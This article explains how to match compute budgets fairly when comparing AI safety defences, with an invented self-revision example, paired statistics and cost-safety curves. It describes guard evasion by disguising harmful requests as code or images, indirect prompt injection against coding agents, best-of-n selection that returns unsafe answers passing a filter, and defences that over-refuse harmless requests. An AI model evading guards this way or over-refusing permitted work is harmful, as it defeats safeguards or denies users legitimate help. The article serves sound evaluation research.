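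Matching total tokens can put a multi-agent system at an unfair disadvantage when prompts are very long. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Had the study matched total tokens, most of the multi-agent system's budget would have gone to reading the same prompt several times. The study therefore matches generated tokens, including hidden reasoning, tool requests and messages between agents. This is sensible for testing whether collaboration helps, but it understates what the multi-agent system would cost to run as a product, because someone still pays for the repeated prompts.

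A compromise is to weight input and output tokens differently. *Escher-Loop* (2026) counts each input token as a quarter of an output token, because the provider charges a quarter as much for it. With 57 input tokens per output token, though, the input would still make up about 93% of the weighted total. The weight also reflects price rather than computation, since reading a token takes about as many FLOP as writing one.

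In one comparison of safety methods, counting calls and measuring elapsed time give different results. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies harmful requests that attackers disguise as code, formal logic or text inside an image so that a safety classifier (a guard) fails to recognise them. The paper's defence, the amplifier, has the target model transcribe any image and restate the request in plain language before the guard reads it. A rival defence, ECSO, converts the image to a caption and answers again if the model flags its own first answer.

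| Compared with the guard alone | Calls to the target model | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | 2.21 times | 1.89 times |
| ECSO | 2.23 times | 3.25 times |

The two defences use the same number of calls, but ECSO takes about 70% more time, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its long captions. The times depend on their hardware and on how many requests they ran at once, and the ECSO figures come from fewer matched cases (22 against 143). Counting calls or time leads to the same verdict here, because ECSO barely reduced attack success. If ECSO had been slightly safer than the amplifier, a researcher who counted calls would have credited ECSO's idea, while one who measured time would have asked what the amplifier could do with 70% more time.

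In the invented example, generated tokens are a reasonable main unit of compute because both conditions use the same model. The team should also record calls, input tokens and time so that readers can check the result in those units.

### What goes on the list

The answering side of the list includes every draft, critique, retry and hidden reasoning token, along with calls to guards, selectors, planners and any other helper models. Helper calls are easy to leave out. For every prompt, SemanticSmooth, another defence in the study by Zhang and colleagues, makes five calls to the target model, five to a model that paraphrases the prompt and five to a model that votes on the answers, so a table of target calls would cover only a third of the total.

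The compute used by the judge that scores the experiment doesn't count toward either system's total, since the judge isn't part of either system. If a method also uses that judge internally, the researchers have to count those calls. They also have a more serious problem, because the method then selects outputs using the same judge that scores them, so both steps share the same errors.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) wrote *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* for regulators, but it is also a useful starting point for counting training compute. They want developers to count everything spent on the way to the final system, including data generation, discarded work and the training of any teacher model. They point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped train V3.

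Two of their exemptions need care in safety research. The first would let developers exclude work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that regulation does not discourage it. A comparison of safety methods tests exactly that work, so excluding it would make every method appear to need no compute. The second would exclude resources that anyone can obtain openly. This makes no difference if both conditions start from the same open model, but if only the new method uses an open guard, the fairest solution is to let the baseline use that guard too, perhaps as its selector.

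The choice of unit also affects which training resources are counted. Casper and colleagues note that machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written data is expensive but takes none. A method trained on 1,000 refusals written by experts would therefore appear to use few resources if measured only in FLOP. They suggest that regulators set separate thresholds for money and compute, and researchers can similarly report both.

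They also recommend an itemised account that gives a description, a calculation and a total for each activity, and justifies every estimate. A short table in an appendix would be enough for most safety papers. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) includes one that labels each entry as "measured" (from logs) or "configured" (from settings). The labels are useful because a configured value is what the researchers expected the system to use, which may differ from what it used.

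### Why the cost has to be measured

An algorithm's description can be a poor guide to how much compute it uses. As described, the amplifier makes three calls to the target model: one to transcribe the image, one to restate the request and one to answer. The guard-alone baseline makes one. Zhang and colleagues checked their logs and found that the defence used 2.21 times as much compute as the baseline, rather than the three times that the call counts suggest.

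The median was 1.58 calls per prompt for attacks in text and 2.17 for attacks in images. They differ because text prompts contain no image to transcribe, so they need at most two calls, and because the target model doesn't have to answer a request that the guard blocks.

If the researchers had built a baseline from the nominal figure, it would have received about a third more calls than the defence used. The mismatch would have been acceptable if the defence had still won, but it could have made a defence with a real advantage look useless.

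Blocked requests use less compute, so the compute used per prompt also depends on which prompts the researchers choose. On ordinary harmless traffic, the guard would block fewer requests and the amplifier would make more calls per prompt. A company should therefore measure compute use on a sample of its own traffic as well as on the safety test.

For the same reason, researchers should compare costs on the same attacks. The medians over all logged runs were 2.06 calls for the amplifier and 0.84 for the guard alone, which would suggest a ratio of 2.45. Zhang and colleagues got a ratio of 2.21 by matching each pair of runs on target model and attack type. When they rebuilt their cost table, they found that the number of calls stayed stable whichever runs they selected, but token counts could change by a factor of two to three.

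In the invented example, the team logs every token that the self-revision method generates and finds an average of 2,700 per prompt. A plain answer takes 300 tokens, so the baseline can generate nine per prompt.

### A good way to spend the budget

A baseline that samples nine answers needs a way to choose among them. For questions with short answers, it can take a majority vote. For free-form answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends drawing independent samples, then adding one call that takes them all as input and selects or combines them. For safety tests, the baseline can use a separate classifier and return the answer it scores as safest.

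The team fixes the sampling temperature and the choice of a 1-billion-parameter classifier before looking at any test results. Reading nine answers takes the classifier about an eighth as many FLOP as the 8-billion-parameter model used to write them. The classifier generates almost no text, so the two conditions still match in generated tokens. They may not match in FLOP, because the self-revision method has to reread its own drafts and critiques. If it rereads a lot of text, the baseline should get more than nine answers to match it in FLOP.

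The baseline could also divide its budget unevenly across prompts. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* includes a baseline called ESC, a form of self-consistency that stops sampling early. It reports that ESC used 674 tokens per problem, compared with 1,386 for a fixed five samples. A safety baseline could similarly stop as soon as the classifier accepts an answer. In the invented example, 80% of first answers are safe. If the classifier recognised all of them, an average budget of nine answers per prompt would allow about 40 further attempts on each remaining prompt. Those attempts would help on prompts the model sometimes answers safely, but with an imperfect classifier they could do harm on prompts where every answer is unsafe.

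A sensible baseline may not be the best one. If the method beats it, the team can claim a gain over nine samples with that classifier, but not over every simple way to use 2,700 tokens. The team should also run both conditions on harmless prompts, because a selector that strongly favours refusals could score better on safety while making the model much less useful.

### Testing the paired difference

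The nine-answer baseline leaves 98 of the 1,000 answers unsafe, and the method leaves 85. With compute matched, the method's gain is therefore 1.3 percentage points, not 11.5. The other 10.2 points came from giving the plain model a larger budget and a selector.

To find out whether chance could explain the 1.3 points, the team compares the two conditions prompt by prompt.

| | Method safe | Method unsafe | Total |
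|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline safe | 857 | 45 | 902 |
| Baseline unsafe | 58 | 40 | 98 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The conditions agree on 897 prompts, so the whole difference comes from the other 103. The baseline alone fails on 58 of these, and the method alone fails on 45. If b and c are these two counts and n is the number of prompts, the difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

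√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a standard error of 1.01 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −0.7 to 3.3 points. An exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.24, which is the probability that fair coin flips would split 103 prompts at least as unevenly as 58 to 45.

The team therefore can't claim that self-revision beats nine plain answers. It also can't claim that the two are equally good, because the interval includes a gain of 3 points, which would remove nearly a third of the baseline's unsafe answers. If the true gain is 1.3 points and the conditions disagree as often as they do here, the team would need about 4,800 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain.

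Treating the two sets of answers as independent would give a standard error of 1.29 points and an interval from −1.2 to 3.8. *Sample More, Reflect Less* estimates that ignoring the pairing widens intervals by a factor of about √2, or 1.4. That is right when the correlation between the two conditions is 0.5. In this example the correlation is about 0.38, so the factor is 1.27.

Reporting the counts of disagreements also reveals changes that largely cancel out in the overall rates. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, attack success against one guard, ThinkGuard, rose only from 79% to 81% when they added the amplifier, but the amplifier had stopped attacks on 10 of the 100 harmful behaviours and let through attacks on 12 others.

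A paired interval still leaves out variation between runs. With another guard, WildGuard, the amplifier lowered attack success from 77% to 68%, with a p-value of 0.049 on the paired test. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole experiment twice, attack success fell by only 1 and 4 points. They also made 20 comparisons of this kind, and the first result was not significant after correcting for them. It is therefore worth repeating at least the main comparison, even when the first interval excludes zero.

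### Comparing a training cost with a cost per query

The team could instead fine-tune the model once so that it gives safer answers without revision. Suppose this takes 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 200 million tokens. The fine-tuned model answers in 300 tokens, while the self-revision method uses 2,700, or 2,400 more per query.

At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the extra tokens take 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 2,400 = 3.84 × 10¹³ FLOP per query. Dividing the training cost by this number gives the break-even point:

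10¹⁹ / (3.84 × 10¹³) ≈ 260,000 queries

Fine-tuning uses more total compute than self-revision below the break-even number of queries, and less above it. At the break-even point, the nine-answer baseline also matches the fine-tuned model's compute, because fine-tuning then adds the equivalent of 2,400 tokens per query, the same as generating nine answers instead of one.

Away from that point, the matched baseline changes with the number of queries. Spread over 10,000 queries, the training compute equals 62,500 extra tokens per query, enough for about 208 more plain answers. Spread over 10 million queries, it equals about 63 tokens, which isn't enough for even one. Researchers who compare a trained method with a method that uses extra calls therefore have to state how many queries they expect. The number of prompts in the test set is the wrong figure to use, because a test set of 1,000 prompts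 would assign 625,000 tokens' worth of training to each one.

The break-even point also depends on what the training total includes. If the team trained five versions and kept one, the total is 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the break-even point rises to 1.3 million queries. Comparing budgets in money instead of FLOP could lower it, because generating text usually uses hardware less efficiently than training does. If a FLOP cost twice as much when answering as in training, the original break-even point would fall to about 130,000 queries.

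Equal compute doesn't mean equal benefit, though. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published benchmark scores for models with different amounts of training. He estimated that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much computation (1.4 orders of magnitude more) when answering to reach the same score. The token counts he gives for one science benchmark, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14. These figures concern general ability and the full training of a model, so the team can't use them to predict how safety fine-tuning trades off against extra samples. The team can use the break-even calculation only to choose which budgets to compare, and then has to measure the unsafe-response rates at those budgets.

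### How matching fails

A baseline can match the method's token count without making good use of the extra tokens. Suppose the team had generated nine plain answers and returned one at random. The baseline would have used 2,700 tokens per prompt and still left about 200 answers unsafe, so the team could have reported an 11.5-point gain "at equal compute". The team can check for this problem by running the baseline with one answer as well as nine. If the extra eight make no difference, the team should look for a better way to use them before it credits the method.

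Prompts for longer reasoning can waste a budget too. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) prompted their single-agent baseline to consider several interpretations before answering. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with 500 thinking tokens, this raised accuracy from 39% to 42% on one set of questions and lowered it from 60% to 45% on another. A researcher who tried only this prompt could have had a poor baseline without knowing it.

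A baseline can also be unrealistically strong. Zhang and colleagues found that their code had given two rival defences the original harmful request, before the attacker had disguised it. A real defender would not have this information. Correcting the error changed the success rate of attacks on these defences by between −4 and +7 points, and the defences became weaker in three of four comparisons.

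Systems with the same token cap may not use the same number of tokens. Tran and Kiela gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same thinking budgets, but on Gemini 2.5 the single agent's visible reasoning levelled off well below the cap, while the multi-agent systems made several calls and produced more of it. Across the models they tested, the single agent used far fewer thinking tokens and usually did as well or better, so the mismatch does not undermine their main conclusion. It would matter where the multi-agent system won, because the extra reasoning could explain the win. With a budget of 500 thinking tokens on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, a sequence of agents scored 66% on one benchmark and the single agent 60%, but the shared cap is not enough to attribute the difference to collaboration.

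Step caps have the same weakness. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* describes an earlier study that gave both systems the same maximum number of iterations. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns, while the centralised multi-agent system averaged 27.7. Researchers can fix this by matching the compute each system actually uses. They can either find the baseline's score at the method's measured compute, as in the curve-based comparison of self-revision methods, or lower the cap until both systems reach it.

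Matching the compute used per answer does not control for tuning, including how prompts are worded. Zhang and colleagues reworded the instruction for restating disguised requests, and attack success fell from 45% to 39% with one new wording and to 28% with another. The wording that lowered it to 28% also made the guard block considerably more harmless requests. In the invented example, a 17-point change would be larger than the headline gain.

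The choice of an internal setting can reverse a result. Pathmanathan and Huang tested their best-of-n selector on a range of ordinary instruction-tuned models. The selector compares a model's internal states, so someone has to choose which layer to read. On StrongREJECT prompts with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, attack success was 25.8% for the first answer, 34.1% with the selector at layer 12 and 23.0% with the selector at the best layer. Unless the researchers choose the layer on separate prompts, the 23.0% figure is too favourable to compare with a baseline that had no setting to tune.

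As with training settings, the remedy is to give both conditions the same number of tuning trials, using prompts separate from the test prompts. Zhang and colleagues made all their design decisions on 100 harmful behaviours, then repeated the experiment on 100 new ones without changing anything. None of the 32 comparisons between the two sets showed a significant difference after correction, which is good evidence that they had not overfitted the defence to the first set.

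Finally, matched budgets can be so large that neither condition has room to improve. If both conditions in the example had 27,000 tokens per prompt and each left 2 of 1,000 answers unsafe, the tie would be very weak evidence of how they compare at 2,700 tokens. Ruiloba Portilla found that benchmark scores level off beyond a certain number of tokens, and that in most periods the run with the most tokens did not have the highest score. Very small budgets can also produce uninformative ties. With 100 thinking tokens, neither the single-agent nor the multi-agent systems tested by Tran and Kiela could produce a useful line of reasoning.

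A pilot run can reveal this problem with little compute. If doubling or halving the budget barely changes the unsafe-response rate in either condition, the team should choose a different budget, or use harder prompts if nearly every answer is already safe.

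## Reporting safety as a curve over cost

A matched baseline compares two conditions at one budget, and the result may not hold at another. In the self-revision example, the team compared its method with nine plain answers at 2,700 tokens per prompt. Suppose it also runs both conditions at 900 and 8,100 tokens. At 300 tokens there is no room to revise, so both conditions return a single plain answer. The table gives the unsafe-response rates.

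| Tokens per prompt | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 8,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers and a classifier | 20.0% | 12.0% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| Self-revision | 20.0% | 15.0% | 8.5% | 5.0% |

At 900 tokens, the baseline is 3 points safer than self-revision. At 2,700, self-revision leads by 1.3 points, which could be chance. At 8,100, it leads by 4.5 points and leaves about half as many unsafe answers as the baseline. Three teams that each matched budgets carefully, but at different levels, could publish three different conclusions.

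Plotting a safety measure against the compute budget shows all of this. If both curves are straight between the measured points on a logarithmic scale, they cross at about 1,900 tokens. But self-revision's small lead at 2,700 tokens might not be real, so it might not overtake the baseline until some higher budget.

### Curves that cross, peak or rise

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports real curves that cross. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long run with splitting them equally among ten independent runs. A task counted as solved if any run solved it.

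| Benchmark | Total budget at which ten short runs overtake one long run |
|---|---|
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | About 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23 to 30 million tokens |

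The crossing points differ by a factor of about a thousand. They also depend on the model. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs even at the largest budget. These are tests of ability, but a safety team faces a similar choice between longer reasoning and best-of-n, and it can't assume a crossing point measured on one set of prompts applies to another. Counting a problem as solved if any of the ten runs succeeds also favours the short runs, because it assumes someone can recognise the right answer among the ten.

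Performance sometimes peaks and then falls as the compute budget grows. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models at 32 budgets between 500 and 16,000 tokens. On 60 competition mathematics problems, accuracy was highest at 12,000 tokens and then fell. A comparison at 16,000 tokens alone would miss the higher accuracy that both models reached with fewer tokens.

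A method can also keep improving but lose its advantage over resampling. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rated the solutions of four agent systems at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It used Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Plain resampling gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, assuming each side can identify its best solution, because a side with ten independent solutions is ten times as likely to have the best of the eleven as a side with one. The agents improved throughout the range, but the gain from each further increase in budget peaked and then shrank. If that trend continued, resampling would eventually catch up.

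In the worst case, a safety method returns unsafe answers more often as its compute budget grows. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a common version of best-of-n, which draws n samples, discards those that fail a safety filter and returns the remaining one with the highest reward score. Suppose that 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer can. If even one of the n samples is of this kind, it outscores every safe answer, so the system returns an unsafe answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which rises with n.

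| Samples (n) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum unsafe-response rate | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |

More generally, they prove that the rate tends to 100% if unsafe answers that pass the filter are sufficiently overrepresented among the very highest reward scores. This can happen even when the average errors of the filter and reward model are tiny. In their experiments with language models, the rate rose because an unsafe answer became more likely to outrank every safe one.

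Limiting how strongly the system favours high scores prevents this runaway increase. Let κ be the share of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter, and let C be the average factor by which selection raised the probability of the answer it returned. A random pick has C = 1. Wachi and colleagues show that the final unsafe-response rate differs from κ by at most

√((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

With κ at 2% and C at 2, the rate cannot exceed 16%, however many samples the system draws. The limit is loose, and it doesn't reduce the 2% that the filter let through.

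### The cost-safety frontier

The cost-safety frontier is the set of tested options that no other option beats. One option beats another if it uses no more compute, is at least as safe, and is strictly better on one of the two. In the self-revision example, the frontier consists of one plain answer at 300 tokens, the baseline at 900, and self-revision at 2,700 and 8,100. The baseline's two larger budgets are not on the frontier because self-revision has a lower unsafe-response rate with the same number of tokens.

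A system that refuses every request would beat all of these options, so the frontier also needs a measure of usefulness on harmless requests, either as a third dimension or as a minimum that every option must meet. A cost curve should report:

- the range of budgets tested
- the realised cost at each point, in a stated unit
- the uncertainty in the difference between conditions at each point
- whether each curve was still changing at the largest budget
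- refusals and answer quality on harmless requests at each budget.

McFadyen and colleagues use a simple rule to decide whether a curve is still changing. If y is the score and the cap is the largest budget, the slope at the end is

[y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

They count a curve as having levelled off if this slope is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. The last step in the self-revision example triples the budget, so the change in the unsafe-response rate over that step is divided by log₁₀ 3. The rate is falling by about 0.6 points per tenfold increase for the baseline and about 7.3 for self-revision, so only the baseline counts as having levelled off.

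The rule needs a lot of data. If the change over the last step has a standard error of 1 point, the slope has a standard error of about 2 points per tenfold increase, so the baseline could still be improving by 4 points per tenfold increase. In the AISI study, a slope of 1 point per tenfold increase means a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs of each, that is one or two runs out of 500.

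### What defences cost in practice

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* measured cost, unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals for 11 defences on six open models. The table shows some of its results for Llama-3.1-8B. The unsafe-acceptance column gives the share of unsafe requests that the model did not reject, and the refusal column covers harmless requests that contain sensitive words.

| Defence | Unsafe acceptance | Latency relative to no defence | Harmless requests fully refused |
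|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 1.0 | 4.8% |
| Self-Reminder | 3.0% | 0.9 | 11.7% |
| Intention Analysis | 2.0% | 1.3 | 14.0% |
| Self-Defend | 1.5% | 1.1 | 17.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 7.0% | 6.0 | 5.2% |

SmoothLLM, which alters the prompt and generates several responses, increased latency and energy use by about 500% (more than 400% in the paper's own summary). Unsafe acceptance fell by only half a percentage point, or about one prompt. On the other five models, latency was also about six times as high, and unsafe acceptance fell by between 0.1 and 4 percentage points.

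The unsafe requests came from XSTest, a set of plainly worded questions, whereas SmoothLLM was designed to disrupt jailbreaks that depend on exact wording. The results therefore don't show that SmoothLLM is useless, and the paper still recommends it against such jailbreaks when users can tolerate the delay. SmoothLLM was also tested at only one setting, so the results can't show whether fewer responses would have worked as well.

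Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, cut unsafe acceptance to 1.5% and increased latency by 8%. On latency and safety alone, it beats SmoothLLM and Intention Analysis. But it refused more than three times as many harmless requests as the undefended model, and accuracy on a set of health questions fell from 53% to 14%. On Mistral-7B, it lowered unsafe acceptance from 28% to 1% but refused 81% of the harmless XSTest requests.

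If the frontier accounts for refusals, SmoothLLM is on it, because no other row in the table has both fewer unsafe answers and fewer refusals. Its place depends on the one prompt that separates it from the undefended model. A frontier drawn without error bars can therefore include a compute-heavy defence that has no detectable benefit.

A defence can require much more compute when it is used with an agent, which carries out tasks by calling tools over many steps. In a single exchange with Llama-3.1-8B, the guard model Llama Guard roughly doubled total tokens but left latency unchanged, because the additional tokens were almost all input. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Evolving Defense* that Llama Guard 3 and another guard, GuardAgent, each roughly quadrupled the tokens an agent used on 286 coding tasks, which they attribute to an extra model call around every tool interaction.

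SED, the paper's own method, turns past failures into written security rules and adds the relevant ones to the agent's prompt. The table gives attack success on the same coding tasks for indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material the agent reads, and direct attacks, which are malicious requests from the user.

| Defence | Tokens per task | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
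| None | 1x | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | About 4x | 43.6% | 41.7% |
| GuardAgent | About 4x | 28.0% | 92.6% |
| SED | Below 1x, excluding learning | 26.1% | 24.0% |

SED used fewer tokens than the undefended agent because its agent refused harmful tasks early instead of completing them. The difference would shrink if most tasks were harmless. The token count also leaves out the learning process, in which a model judges each completed task and writes rules from the failures. Le and colleagues estimate that this adds roughly one more reading of the full record per task. If an agent rereads its growing history over ten steps, one more reading adds just under a fifth to its input. SED could then use more tokens than no defence, but it would still use far fewer than the guards.

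No condition gave the undefended agent four times as many tokens, which it could have used, for example, to check its own actions. The comparison therefore can't show whether the guards are a good use of the extra tokens.

### When a small budget makes a model look safe

When a safety claim relies on a model being unable to do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack, a small test budget can make the model look safer than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates the size of this effect using a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to 14.

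The token budget also changed how fast models appeared to improve. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If the trend were 60% steeper, they would double about every 2.9 months, although the earlier estimate covers a longer period.

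A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and models completed it only when they had at least 30 million tokens. Even the 14-hour estimate may be too low, since McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they tested on AISI's shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

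Other evidence makes it less clear that newer models generally gain more from extra tokens. Ruiloba Portilla found that curves shifted upward over time but that the gain per token showed no consistent trend. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Extra compute did not help everywhere. In a single long run on HealthBench, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points on average, and every model levelled off within the usual budget. When the same total budget was split into ten runs and the best one counted, models reached a set score on 78% of HealthBench questions, up from 50%. The plateau in single runs therefore doesn't establish a limit on what the models can do.

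AISI's post refers to two technical papers. The first, published by McFadyen and colleagues in June 2026, supports the general claim about budgets, but its main analyses concern benchmark scores, not time horizons. The second, on decomposing the curves, does not appear to be out yet. AISI also lists as forthcoming the details of how tokens relate to human time and the finding that newer models do worse on some tasks, so outsiders can't yet fully check them.

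A model might pass a safety threshold test only because the test stopped early. In its March 2026 post *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The compute confound is reversed here, because extra compute in the test makes a model look more dangerous. If researchers test a model with a smaller budget after safety training than before it, the training could appear to have removed an ability that the model still has.

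Low-budget results still indicate what an attacker with few resources could do. The high end of the curve is more relevant to well-funded attackers, and a plateau there may depend on which models researchers test. A study by AISI found no plateau on two simulated networks, where raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. On one of those networks, McFadyen and colleagues later found that two of five models levelled off within 100 million tokens: the oldest, which made little progress, and the newest, which completed most of the steps.

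### The case for methods that turn compute into safety

Some researchers would object that giving the baseline as much compute as the safety method cancels out the method's main benefit, which is that it improves with more compute. *The Sweet Lesson*, an online essay, argues that solutions to AI safety should improve in this way. It builds on Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods which exploit growing compute tend to win in the long run. The essay's examples include reasoning about safety rules before answering, and debates that give a judge more confidence the longer they run.

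Extra compute at answering time also has the practical advantage that developers can use more of it in high-stakes settings, as Zaremba and colleagues point out. With a method's curve of safety against compute, a company can pick a low-compute setting for ordinary requests and a high-compute one for dangerous topics. A model whose safety comes only from training doesn't offer this choice.

These are good reasons not to judge such a method at a single budget, but the baseline still needs an equal budget at each point on the curve. Plotting a curve for each method can show whether the new one keeps improving after simpler ones stop. In the self-revision example, tripling the budget from 2,700 tokens lowers the baseline's unsafe-response rate by 0.3 percentage points and self-revision's by 3.5. A buyer who wants a rate of 5% can reach it with self-revision but not with the baseline at any budget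 tested.

*Saffron-1* (2025) reports a curve of this kind for a safety method that searches among possible continuations of an answer. The analysis covers several search widths, and attack success on one set of harmful requests fell from 89.7% with no defence to 49.7% at a width of 16. This is good evidence that using more compute for the search improves safety. The analysis uses the undefended model as its reference, so a second curve for ordinary best-of-n would be needed to show that the search uses compute efficiently.

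The curve also lets a buyer work out how many tokens each improvement takes. For the baseline, going from 300 to 900 tokens per prompt prevents 80 unsafe answers per 1,000 harmful prompts, or one for every 7,500 extra tokens. For self-revision, going from 2,700 to 8,100 tokens prevents 35, or one for about every 154,000 extra tokens. If the system uses the same number of tokens on every request and only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the second figure rises to about 154 million. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, preventing one unsafe answer would then cost about $1,540. That could be worth paying to prevent advice on making weapons, but not to prevent a mild insult.

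A curve can't show that a method will keep working beyond the tested range. *The Sweet Lesson* therefore calls for theory about whether each method would be safe in the limit of unlimited resources. A comment on the essay cites RLHF as a cautionary example, because optimising hard against a reward model can keep raising the reward after true quality has started to fall. Zaremba and colleagues likewise leave open whether attack success would tend to zero in every setting.

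### The cost of drawing a curve

Measuring these curves for agents is expensive. AISI reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, five runs on each of the 71 cyber tasks in the later study would cost about $3,550 per model, or $7,100 to compare a model with and without a safety method. Some runs by AISI's partner Irregular, which used a different limit, cost nearly $100 each.

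The compute is much easier to justify for tests of single answers. The four budgets in the self-revision example add up to 12,000 tokens per prompt. With 1,000 prompts and two conditions, the team would generate 24 million tokens, less than half the limit for one AISI run. Judging the answers would cost extra, especially if people did it.

Researchers don't always need a separate run for each budget, because one set of long runs can give the whole curve. McFadyen and colleagues record when each run first reaches its best score, then calculate how many runs had succeeded by each smaller budget. The method also works for attackers, who need only one success, and the risk-compute curves described earlier count success in a similar way.

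A curve for a safety method should score the one answer the user would receive at each budget, because the latest draft may be worse than an earlier one. A curve that credits the best draft so far cannot show this decline. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues found that models often reached a correct answer and then abandoned it, so scoring only the last submission lowered the results. For self-revision, researchers can save every draft and score each as if the system had stopped there. For best-of-n, they can store a large set of answers and apply the selector to smaller subsets. Neither shortcut is accurate for a system that plans differently when it knows its budget is small.

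If even this takes too much compute, testing the method at three budgets (its normal one, a much smaller one and a much larger one) is still much better than testing it at one. Researchers can also run the largest budget on only a random fifth of the prompts. This makes the standard error at that point on the curve about 2.2 times as large, but they would still be able to detect a big change.

Statistical models can fill in some of the missing points. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates a model's ability from a limited number of queries, then predicts how its success will grow with repeated samples. Its curves were more accurate than the usual approach's on the same limited data, and abilities estimated on easier questions also predicted results on harder ones. AISI is developing methods for forecasting high-budget results from runs with smaller budgets.

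Forecasts are riskier when a rare failure becomes common at high budgets. Suppose one sample in 10,000 is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe answer, and no other unsafe sample gets through. The unsafe-response rate would be about 0.1% with 10 samples, 1% with 100 and 63% with 10,000. A test on 1,000 prompts with 10 samples each would probably find at most one unsafe answer, which is too little information to predict the rest of the curve.
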